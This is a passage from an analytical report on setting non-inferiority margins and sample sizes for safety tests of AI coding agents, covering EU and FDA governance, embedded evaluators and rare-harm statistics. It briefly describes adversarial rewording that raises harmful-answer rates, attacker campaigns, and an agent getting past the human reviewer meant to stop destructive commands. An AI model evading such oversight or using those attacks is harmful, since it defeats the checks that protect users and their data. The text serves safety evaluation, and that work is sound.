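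Drug trials give some idea of what happens when the people running a test choose the margin. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials on Drugs* (Wangge et al., 2010) reviewed 232 trials. Almost all (97.8%) reported a margin, but only 45.7% reported how the researchers had arrived at it. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored and almost always favor the industry sponsor* (Flacco et al., 2015) found that 55 of 57 company-funded non-inferiority or equivalence trials produced the result the sponsor wanted. Generous margins are one possible explanation. Companies may also run such trials mainly on drugs they expect to succeed, or leave failures unpublished, so the count does not show that sponsors chose margins to suit themselves.

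Manufacturers can also profit from changing a product without improving it. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes how companies have done this by changing a product so often that competitors struggle to compare theirs with it, by extending a patent, and by selling a supposedly new version. An AI developer has similar motives to release changes often, and each release is another chance to argue for a wide margin.

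Safety staff can be biased the other way, toward a margin so narrow that almost nothing passes, because their colleagues will blame them for a wiped database but probably not for a useful feature that never reached customers. This is a reason to let them derive the margin but not decide how much harm is tolerable.

One reasonable division of the work looks like this:

| Party | Tolerable harm | Margin | Pass or fail |
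|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Supplies figures on benefits and expected use | Supplies volume forecasts | No role |
| Safety team | Advises | Derives it | Runs the test |
| Board | Approves a harm budget | Approves exceptions | Hears disputes |
| Outside evaluator | Advises | Checks the derivation | Confirms the result |
| Regulator | Limits severe harms | Can approve it in advance | Can audit the test |
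| Deployer of another company's model | Decides for its own product | Derives it from its own traffic | Tests its own configuration |
| People exposed to the harm | Have a say before the decision | No role | Can read the result |

A board is responsible for both the company's revenue and the harm its products do, so it can judge the trade-off better than a team responsible for only one. It meets too rarely to consider every new scaffold, but it could approve a harm budget for each product once or twice a year and leave the safety team to derive individual margins. However, board members have a financial interest in the company, so their approval is weak protection for people who are not customers. Harm to those people is the strongest reason for a regulator to set a limit, because a regulator has a public mandate that boards and outside evaluators lack.

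A business that builds a product on someone else's model has to set its own margin. Suppose the provider changes its safeguards and finds that harmful actions rise by an average of 0.1 pp across all its customers. The rise for the coding assistant could still be 0.8 pp, and the provider does not know how much a deleted database harms the assistant's users. The business knows its users and its volume, but it may have too little traffic for a large test and no access to the provider's safety records. Its contract with the provider should therefore require notice of changes and enough information to test them.

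### What the EU leaves to the developer

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the companies that build the most advanced models set their own standard for acceptable risk. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's safety chapter requires a company to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based at least on a model's capabilities, and to include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify why that method ensures acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then reassess the risks.

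Measure 4.1 also requires a "safety margin", which is almost the opposite of a non-inferiority margin. The Code's safety margin is a buffer for uncertainty, and it must allow for the possibility that the model's capabilities improve after the assessment, that the evaluations missed some of what the model can do, or that someone gets around the safeguards. Increasing this buffer makes approval harder, whereas increasing a non-inferiority margin makes approval easier because it allows a larger loss. A developer that reports having "increased the margin" could therefore have made its standard for approval stricter or looser.

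The two can work together. With $U$ for the upper confidence limit on the change in harm rate and $s$ for the buffer, the candidate passes if

$$U < \Delta - s$$

The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the test results. The buffer can cover problems that running more tasks would not fix, such as test tasks that are easier than real ones. If the coding assistant's developer kept $\Delta$ at 0.5 pp and set a buffer of 0.1 pp, a candidate with an upper limit of 0.4 pp would no longer pass.

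The Code also describes how a company can divide responsibility. Measure 8.1 presumes that a large company has done so properly if it follows this arrangement:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees risk management.
- Executives who run activities such as research or product development own the risks, which means they manage them and lead the response to serious incidents.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and carries out risk assessments. This person must not also be responsible for the business activities that may create the risks.
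- An internal audit function, with outside help where appropriate, gives the board assurance that the process is adequate.

This separates the people who want a release from those who assess its risk. But Measure 8.1 does not specify who chooses the acceptance criteria, so a head of product could still set a lenient standard for the chief risk officer to apply. A developer that used this arrangement for everyday harms would need to add a rule that the product side may not set the harm budget.

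Under Measure 7.2, the company's Model Report to the AI Office must include the safety margins the company used, how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced that decision. The company must give the AI Office its full risk framework within five business days of confirming it. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the criteria before the company applies them.

Companies' frameworks have also kept the final decision in-house. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, but leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Google's February 2025 framework left it to an unnamed corporate governance body. These procedures cover catastrophic risks from new models, so a product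 manager could probably approve a new scaffold for a coding assistant without involving any of these people.

### What embedded assessors may see and publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Evaluators must be independent, and Anthropic's definition of independence includes holding no equity in the company they assess.

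Dmytro Syzov (2026) quotes further terms on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

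Earlier terms were less favourable to the evaluator. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check the company's reasoning but not the data behind it.

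Better access does not guarantee that the public sees the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected them, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

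OpenAI's assessors work under tighter limits. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, the models' raw reasoning, and selected internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they may see anything more. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined, and the board's Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted findings. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

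*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and attaches particular importance to its right to explain the limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes other terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

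Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) makes the same comparison, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Assessors under these agreements can influence a release by what they publish and by raising concerns with the company or its board, but the terms Transluce lists do not let it stop one. OpenAI's first assessments also focus on models during training and internal use, so they are unlikely to examine the margin for a new coding scaffold. There is a good argument for extending the assessments to deployments. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as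 much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, and a changed deployment alters those controls.

An outside evaluator is most useful for deciding whether a test has passed, because a company may read a borderline result in its own favour. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had both set the threshold and judged whether its models had reached it.

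*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

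A non-inferiority test would treat such a result differently, because the upper end of the interval must also be below the limit. If the coding assistant's harm rate rose by an estimated 0.49 pp, with an interval reaching 0.7 pp, its developer could not claim that the rise was below 0.5 pp. Agreeing on this rule beforehand leaves less room to interpret the result favourably.

### When a regulator approves the criteria first

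Makers of medical software in the United States can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve their test for future changes before they make the changes. Feng and colleagues describe an early version of this idea, which the FDA proposed in 2019. The manufacturer would list the modifications it expected to make and write a protocol for checking that each was acceptable. Once the FDA had approved both documents, the manufacturer could release changes that followed them without another review. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, called predetermined change control plans.

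The FDA decides whether the acceptance criteria are good enough before anyone knows how a particular change will perform. The manufacturer later runs the tests and applies the criteria. Under the EU Code, by contrast, the developer both writes and applies the criteria.

For the coding assistant, a similar plan might allow scaffolds with up to four agents if the tools and permissions stay the same, the test rules out a 0.5 pp increase in recoverable harms, and a person still approves every database deletion. A fifth agent or a new shell tool would need separate approval. No AI regulator currently approves such plans for ordinary coding assistants, but a board or a large customer could.

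Advance approval has its own weaknesses. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers benefit from listing as many possible modifications as the FDA will allow. The regulator knows less about what it is approving when the list is broader. The 2019 proposal also did not specify designs for the protocol, so somebody still had to choose the margins and the tolerable rate of wrong approvals. Feng and colleagues leave the choice of error rate to manufacturers and regulators.

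They do propose a useful condition for accepting a change, which is that the new version must be non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. For example, a new version of diagnostic software might be acceptable if it identified a slightly smaller share of sick patients but raised fewer false alarms. This condition prevents a manufacturer from using the margin to release a change that improves nothing.

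### Fixing the margin before the results

Separating the decisions helps little if people can revise them after seeing the data. Researchers guard against this by pre-registering their studies. They write down their hypotheses and methods before collecting results and deposit the document somewhere that records the date and prevents later edits. For a safety test, the document should list the harm measures, the margin and the reasons for it, the number of tasks, the grader, the statistical method and the rules for excluding runs. A developer that wants to keep its plans confidential could deposit them with an outside evaluator.

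The developer should register every attempt, including those that fail. If a candidate's true worsening equals the margin, one test wrongly passes it about 2.5% of the time. If the developer repeats the test ten times with new tasks and reports only the best result, the chance of a wrong pass rises to about 22%.

The choice of grader also needs to be on record, because graders can disagree widely. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of AI models to make them propose more or fewer harmful tool calls. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-70B, the rate of harmful calls rose by 30.0 pp when Claude was the grader and by 11.4 pp when Grok was. A developer that could choose the grader after seeing the results might be able to pass the test without changing the margin.

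*PRISM* also openly reports a margin that was set late. Bonás and colleagues compared two ways of working out how to alter a model, one using labels from the model's own responses and the other using labels from a compressed copy's responses. Ordinary significance tests found no difference between the two in how much they changed the rate of harmful calls, and the researchers correctly noted that this did not establish equivalence. They had already seen the main results when a reviewer suggested testing for equivalence with a margin of ±7 pp, and all five comparisons passed.

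The researchers labelled this analysis exploratory and disclosed that nobody had shown a difference of 7 pp to be negligible in practice. The furthest any interval extended from zero was −5.47 pp, so one comparison would have failed with a margin of ±5 pp. The reviewer may have had good reasons for choosing 7 pp, but readers cannot know whether the reviewer would have chosen the same margin if the intervals had been wider.

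The margin is also too wide to define practical equivalence for Ministral-3-8B, where both methods changed the rate of harmful calls by only about 6 or 7 pp. If one method had done nothing, the true difference between them would have been about 6 pp, which is still inside the margin, although the test might not have been precise enough to pass the ineffective method.

The intervals still exclude differences larger than about 5.5 pp in these five comparisons, given the labels and the test scenarios. A reader who had already decided to tolerate 7 pp for some other purpose could use that finding. But a margin set after the test cannot show that 7 pp is tolerable, and a developer could not use one to sign off a release. A developer that forgot to set a margin before a test could ask people who have not seen the results to set one, though running the test again with new tasks would be safer.

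A rule set in advance can also fall short of a non-inferiority test. Bonás and colleagues required that an alteration not reduce a model's accuracy on legitimate tool use by more than 5 pp, and used 86 tasks to choose how strongly to alter each model. They applied the rule to the measured drop, not to the upper limit of its interval, so a model could lose four of the 86 tasks and qualify even though its true loss might be well above 5 pp. They said that passing this check did not establish non-inferiority.

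### People who never agreed to the risk

Even a margin that the right people set in advance permits some harm, and the people who suffer it may gain nothing. Silvio Garattini and Vittorio Bertele' made this objection to drug trials in *Non-inferiority trials are unethical because they disregard patients' interests* (*Lancet*, 2007). They argued that such trials expose patients to a possible loss to benefit the manufacturer, which can sell a new drug without showing that it improves on the existing one.

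One reply is that the margin is the size of loss the trial is meant to rule out, not the loss doctors expect. Many new drugs that pass are as good as the old ones. Another is that a slightly less effective drug may be easier to take, cheaper or less likely to cause side effects, and some patients cannot tolerate the standard treatment. Requiring every new drug to beat the existing one on its main effect would keep such alternatives off the market. These replies are strongest when the manufacturer shows that the new drug has one of these other advantages. If it has none, Garattini and Bertele' have a strong case.

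Supporters of non-inferiority trials can also point out that participants give informed consent, that an ethics committee reviews the trial and that anyone can leave. This reply depends on the consent form telling patients plainly that the new drug may be somewhat worse.

AI testing avoids part of the problem, because a developer can run the assistant in a sealed environment where any databases it deletes belong to nobody. The people at risk use the product after release or depend on someone who does. They usually receive no consent form. Many do not know that the scaffold has changed, and they may be unable to keep the old one. A company that buys the assistant may have accepted updates in its contract, but its own customers, whose records are in the database, have not. The argument from consent therefore fails for most of the people the margin affects.

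The other replies carry over better, since many candidates that pass will be no worse than the reference and some will benefit the people exposed. A developer can also withdraw a bad scaffold much faster than a doctor can undo a patient's treatment, though withdrawing it won't restore a deleted database that has no backup. Feng and colleagues propose requiring a demonstrated improvement on at least one measure, which would exclude the worst cases as long as saving the developer money does not count as an improvement.

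A developer can also do more to consult the people exposed to the risk. The EU Code lists surveys, lay interviews and community consultations among the ways to gather information about a risk, but it doesn't give the people consulted a vote on whether the risk is acceptable. The developer has to describe the margin in terms people can judge if the consultation is to be meaningful. For a programmer who gives the assistant 20 hazard-prone tasks a month, a margin of 0.5 pp would allow at most about one additional harmful action every ten months on average. Some programmers would accept that for a faster assistant and others would not, so the developer could offer the new scaffold as an option before making it the default. Bystanders cannot opt out, so the developer should allow a much smaller increase, or none, in harms that reach them.

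## Sample size, test design and harms too rare to count

A non-inferiority test with too few tasks will fail most acceptable candidates. An adequate test takes thousands of tasks for the coding assistant's 2% harm rate, and can take more than 100,000 for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. Most developers will also need other kinds of evidence for harms that rare.

### How many tasks to run

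In the simplest design, the reference and the candidate each get their own random sample of tasks. If both cause harm at the same true rate $p$, the number of tasks each one needs is

$$n = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\frac{2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

$z_\alpha$ depends on the chance of a false approval that the developer will accept. It is 1.645 for 5% and 1.960 for 2.5%. $z_\beta$ depends on the power and is 0.842 for 80%. The variance of the measured difference between two equally harmful configurations is $2p(1-p)/n$, so the formula makes the sample large enough to distinguish the margin from chance variation.

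With $p$ = 2% and a margin of 0.5 pp, each configuration needs about 9,700 tasks at 5% error and 12,300 at 2.5%. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed.

| Margin | Tasks per configuration, 5% error | Tasks per configuration, 2.5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pp | 2,400 | 3,100 |
| 0.5 pp | 9,700 | 12,300 |
| 0.25 pp | 38,800 | 49,200 |
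| 0.1 pp | 242,000 | 308,000 |

These figures give a candidate that is exactly as harmful as the reference an 80% chance of passing. A candidate that is truly 0.2 pp worse is still within the 0.5 pp margin, but it would need about 36,000 tasks per configuration for the same chance at 2.5% error. Making the scaffold safer reduces the number of tasks needed, to about 6,000 per configuration if the candidate is truly 0.2 pp better.

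Few published studies are this large for any single model. Gringras ran 60,112 evaluations, but only about 2,500 for each model in each condition. If the conditions use separate tasks and the harm rate is 2%, a test of that size has 80% power only for margins of about 1.1 percentage points or more.

### Giving both versions the same tasks

Some tasks are much more dangerous than others. If the candidate happens to get more of the dangerous ones, it will look worse than it is. Running both configurations on the same tasks removes this source of error. The number of tasks then depends on $d$, the share on which the two configurations disagree, meaning that one causes harm and the other does not:

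$$n = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\frac{d}{\Delta^2}$$

If the configurations disagree on 1.5% of tasks, the assistant's developer needs about 3,700 tasks at 5% error, or 4,700 at 2.5%. Each task requires two runs, so testing at 5% error takes 7,400 runs, compared with 19,400 for separate samples. If the two sets of results were unrelated, $d$ would be $2p(1-p)$, or 3.9%, and pairing would save no runs.

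The developer can roughly estimate $d$ by running the reference twice on the same thousand or so tasks. Agents behave somewhat randomly, so results will differ on some tasks even between identical configurations, and a new scaffold will usually add more differences.

Pairing also gives the developer a list of the tasks that have become harmful. *The Regression Tax* (2026) compares AI agents with and without a library of written skills on the same 486 tasks and counts the tasks gained and lost. Its significance test excludes tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail. A non-inferiority test has to keep those tasks in the denominator, because the margin is a share of all tasks.

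A paired test can provide very little information if the two versions rarely disagree. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, studied software that replaces a model's answer when the model seems unsure. With 60 tasks, an ordinary two-sided test needed at least six disagreements to reach significance, even if all of them went in the same direction. The test would have detected a true improvement of 5 percentage points only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would have taken 157 tasks. On one set of problems, the model made only four errors that the software could correct, so even correcting all four could not have produced a significant result.

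Sethi also found that three of the methods never replaced an answer on the 60 arithmetic problems. A component that never acts produces a null result in a test for improvement but a pass in a non-inferiority test. If the coding assistant's new scaffold calls extra agents only on long tasks and all the test tasks are short, the two configurations will behave almost identically. The developer should therefore record how often each changed component operates during the test.

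### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Running a task several times gives a better estimate of how an agent handles that task. It provides less information about other tasks, because every run has the same files, instructions and opportunities for damage. *AgentRewind* (2026), a study of a method for helping agents recover from mistakes, ran each configuration repeatedly on 82 tasks. Its main analysis averages the runs of each task before comparing configurations, because treating every run as independent overstates statistical significance.

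Suppose a developer runs both configurations $m$ times on each of $T$ tasks. The variance of the measured difference is

$$\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/m}{T}$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much the true effect of the change varies from task to task and $\sigma^2$ measures chance variation between runs. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

Ignoring this can make false approvals much more common. Suppose that, with disagreements at 1.5%, a third of the variance comes from real differences between tasks and the rest from chance. A developer runs 942 tasks five times each and analyses the results as if they came from 4,710 separate tasks. The standard error it calculates will be about a third too small, which raises its chance of a false approval from 2.5% to about 10%.

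Tasks written from the same template cause a similar problem. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts in each family and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 12,300 prompts provide about as much information as 3,600 independent ones.

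Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Stateful CARS*, give a good example of a test with too few tasks. They built software that learns which tool calls are bound to fail and blocks them in later tasks, and tested it with AI agents on 15 customer-service tasks for a shop. They set the margin in advance at 0.10 on the agent's reward, which measures success rather than harm. Six variants of the experiment used the same tasks, so the 90 paired runs contained only 15 independent units. After averaging each task's runs, they measured no change in reward, with a 95% interval from −0.089 to +0.100.

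The lower limit is just inside the margin, but Shihab and colleagues concluded that 15 tasks could not establish non-inferiority. The interval averages over variants with two different models, and four of the six variants failed individually because their intervals were too wide, which shows a lack of data rather than harm. Two variants of the same set-up changed the reward by 0.133, one up and one down. If a single task had gone from success to failure in every variant, the average would have fallen by 0.067. The researchers estimate that the question needs 10 to 100 times as many tasks. The pairing formula gives about 260 tasks for the model whose outcome changed on 5 of the 15, which is within that range.

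*CoVeR* (2026), a study of when AI search agents should have their work checked, had a similar result. It established non-inferiority in accuracy at a margin of 2 pp on every dataset it analysed, but could not do so at 1 pp on one of them. The paper correctly attributes this to limited power from a small test rather than an observed loss of accuracy.

### Passing several tests at once

A developer that sets a separate margin for each serious harm needs even more tasks. The extra tests do not make a false approval more likely, because a candidate that deletes too many databases must still pass the test for deletions.

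The cost falls on harmless candidates. If there are five independent tests with 80% power each, a harmless candidate passes them all only 33% of the time:

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

To give the changed deployment an 80% chance of passing all five tests, the developer has to raise the power of each test to 95.6%. For the harm with a 2% rate and a 0.5 pp margin, this increases the sample from 12,300 to about 21,100 tasks per configuration. The increase is smaller if the test results tend to agree, for example because the same runs cause several of the harms. All five tests can use the same tasks, provided the tasks offer enough opportunities for each harm.

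The harm with the tightest margin usually determines the size of the whole test. The coding assistant deletes a live database in 0.1% of tasks, and the severity-weighted budget allows a margin of 0.004 percentage points for this harm. Testing that margin with separate samples would take about 9.8 million tasks per configuration.

### When a harm almost never happens

If a severe harm occurs in 1 task in 10,000 and the margin is also 1 in 10,000, its rate could almost double and still be within the margin. Even this generous margin requires about 124,000 tasks per configuration at 5% error, or 157,000 at 2.5%. At the 5% level, each configuration has to cause the harm about 12 times before the comparison is precise enough, however many tasks that takes. With so few events, exact methods are safer than the simple formula, but they require somewhat larger samples.

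Most tests of rare harms are much smaller and end without a single event. The probability of that result is $(1-p)^n$, which can be high even when the harm is real. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a study that varied how often an AI model's tools failed. At the three lowest failure rates, none of the 90 relevant test conditions produced a failure, so a graph of the results wrongly made it look as if the model had stopped reacting to failures.

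A clean result can still put an upper limit on the harm rate. Statisticians find the highest rate that would produce no events at least 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the rule of three, and it is how 3,000 tasks without a password leak gave a 95% confidence limit of about 0.1%. A single leak would raise that limit to about 0.16%. Even a run with no leaks doesn't rule out rare harm, because an assistant that does harm once in 10,000 tasks would have a 74% chance of completing 3,000 without incident.

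Even many clean results provide little evidence about very rare harms. Kaur calculates how much a clean result should lower the odds that a model has a given harm rate rather than half that rate. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve those odds. The rule of three also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. When Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries, the prompts in each set resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may resemble actual attacks more closely than they resemble these queries.

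*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) presents a formal test for this situation. The evaluator chooses a threshold in advance and may call the capability absent only if the data rule out a success rate at or above it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were too small to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

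They also propose a sequential version, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. After each trial, the evaluator updates the relative likelihood of a safe rate and a dangerous one, and stops when it reaches a preset limit. Suppose the coding assistant's developer wants to distinguish a harm rate of 0.01% from one of 0.1%, and will stop when the data favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. It could stop after about 3,300 clean tasks. One harmful result would add about 2,600 clean tasks to that number.

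This kind of early stopping is not valid with an ordinary test. If a developer checks a non-inferiority test up to five times as results arrive and stops the first time the result passes, the chance of a false approval rises from 2.5% to about 7%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give corrections for testing several capabilities at once. These suit an evaluator that wants to publish a separate conclusion about each capability, but a developer that approves a candidate only if it passes every test does not need them.

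### Learning about rare harms from smaller samples

Several recent methods get more information from each test prompt. A prompt that produces a safe answer once may still occasionally produce a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the probability of the harmful behaviour for each prompt, then examines how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

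To make a forecast, they convert each probability $q$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log q)$$

For the most dangerous prompts, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the number of prompts expected after release. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, it used 900 prompts to forecast the most dangerous prompt among 90,000, and 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

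That accuracy is good enough for an early warning but not for a non-inferiority test whose margin allows a harm to at most double. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten prompts score highest, and they assume that prompts after release will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues used Claude models from 2024 and mostly measured the probability of specific words, so it is uncertain how well the method works for agents that take many steps.

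Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make harmful answers more common and then correct for having done so. They alter a model's internal activity to produce a less safe version $Q$ of the original model $P$, and sample $k$ answers from it. The estimate of the original model's harm rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

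where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 if it is not. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a harm. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary counting.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so a business that uses a hosted model cannot apply it. Angell and colleagues tested it on single answers from five fairly small open models. They explain how to extend it to longer conversations but have not done so. The harm an agent causes also depends on what its tools return, which would make the calculation harder.

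*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) is closer to a non-inferiority problem because it compares two rare failure rates, those of a model before and after training on examples of secure behaviour. Each version typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs, and it took a few hundred thousand runs to show by direct counting that the training had helped. The researchers obtained comparable estimates from 4,096 runs, about 87 times fewer, by making failures artificially more common. They attribute part of that first success to luck and try to turn the rest into a reliable procedure.

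### Other ways to limit severe harms

A developer can also concentrate its test on the most dangerous tasks. Suppose almost all of the assistant's severe failures occur in the 1% of tasks where it has access to a live database. If the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, the rate within that group is about 1%. Testing whether that rate has doubled takes about 1,600 tasks per configuration at 2.5% error, roughly a hundredth of the number needed when sampling from all tasks.

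Such an enriched test set will miss the harm if the new scaffold starts to cause it in the other 99% of tasks. The developer therefore also needs some ordinary tasks, and a good reason to think the change has not shifted the risk to other tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a more systematic method, which learns where failures are concentrated, takes more samples there and weights the results to recover the overall failure rate. The method aims to measure rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

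*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a method for directing extra runs to prompts that probably hide failures. This is an efficient way to find problems, but without weighting, the share of failures in those runs would greatly overstate the rate in ordinary use.

Another option is to measure the events that lead up to a harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) suggests breaking a task into smaller steps when a model's measured success rate on the whole task is zero. For the coding assistant, suppose that it connects to a live database in 5% of tasks, issues a destructive command in 4% of those, and gets past the person who should stop it 5% of the time. The overall rate is

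$$0.05 \times 0.04 \times 0.05 = 0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000. Each step is common enough to measure, but the developer has to divide the margin between them. If all three rates rose by 30%, the overall rate would more than double. Allowing each to rise by no more than 26% keeps the total increase below a factor of two. Testing all three steps would then take about 14,400 tasks per configuration, with 80% power for each step, which is still about a tenth of the number needed to count the final harm.

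The multiplication is valid only if the developer measures each step in the situations that the earlier steps produce. A reviewer who catches 95% of planted commands may catch far fewer when a confident agent explains why a command is safe. The developer also has to know every route to the harm, and a new scaffold may create one that bypasses these steps.

Developers sometimes argue that a severe harm cannot happen because the model lacks the ability to cause it. This argument is fragile when the scaffold changes. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers can justify deploying advanced AI, warns that later improvements in scaffolding could make a system dangerous, so developers must show that its abilities fall well short of what the harm requires. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but thinks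 confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. The argument does not apply to ordinary destructive actions, because any useful coding assistant can delete a database.

An absolute cap on the harm rate takes less testing than a comparison because only the candidate has to run. By the rule of three, about 30,000 tasks without the harm would show with 95% confidence that it occurs less than once in 10,000 tasks. But the candidate has to be much safer than the cap to have a good chance of passing. It would pass 74% of the time if its true rate were 1 in 100,000, but only 22% of the time if its true rate were half the cap. A very safe product could also become much worse and still stay under the cap, so a cap cannot replace a comparison where one is feasible.

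The developer can also cap the damage from each failure. It could have the software back up data before every deletion, or block the assistant from changing more than a fixed number of records without approval. Engineers can test such a control by issuing forbidden commands themselves, without waiting for the assistant to make a rare mistake. For irreversible harms, restricting permissions and damage is the best of these options because it does not depend on an accurate estimate of a tiny probability. Engineers can then use enriched tests and precursor events to check whether the restrictions still work when the scaffold changes.

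### When someone is looking for the worst case

The methods so far mostly estimate how often harm occurs when users behave normally. Attackers don't choose tasks at random. They look for the input that works best, and they can try again when it fails. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

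$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

Two configurations with the same average rate of harm can also offer attackers very different opportunities. One might cause harm with probability 0.01% on every task, while the other always causes harm on one task in 10,000 and never on the rest. A non-inferiority test on the average would not distinguish them, but an attacker who discovered the vulnerable task could exploit it in the second configuration as often as they liked.

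Small changes in wording can have effects of this size. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 harmless-looking ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million for the original wording to 28% for the worst rewording. They also sampled 10,000 answers to each question in its original wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times.

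Kaur argues that tests against attackers should count whole campaigns rather than prompts. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in response to the last answer, has run one independent trial. Repeating it means starting again with a different attacker or random seed and no shared information. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign would then provide as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. If the campaign would succeed 85% of the time even against the acceptable model, five failures would provide less evidence than the single failure in the first case.

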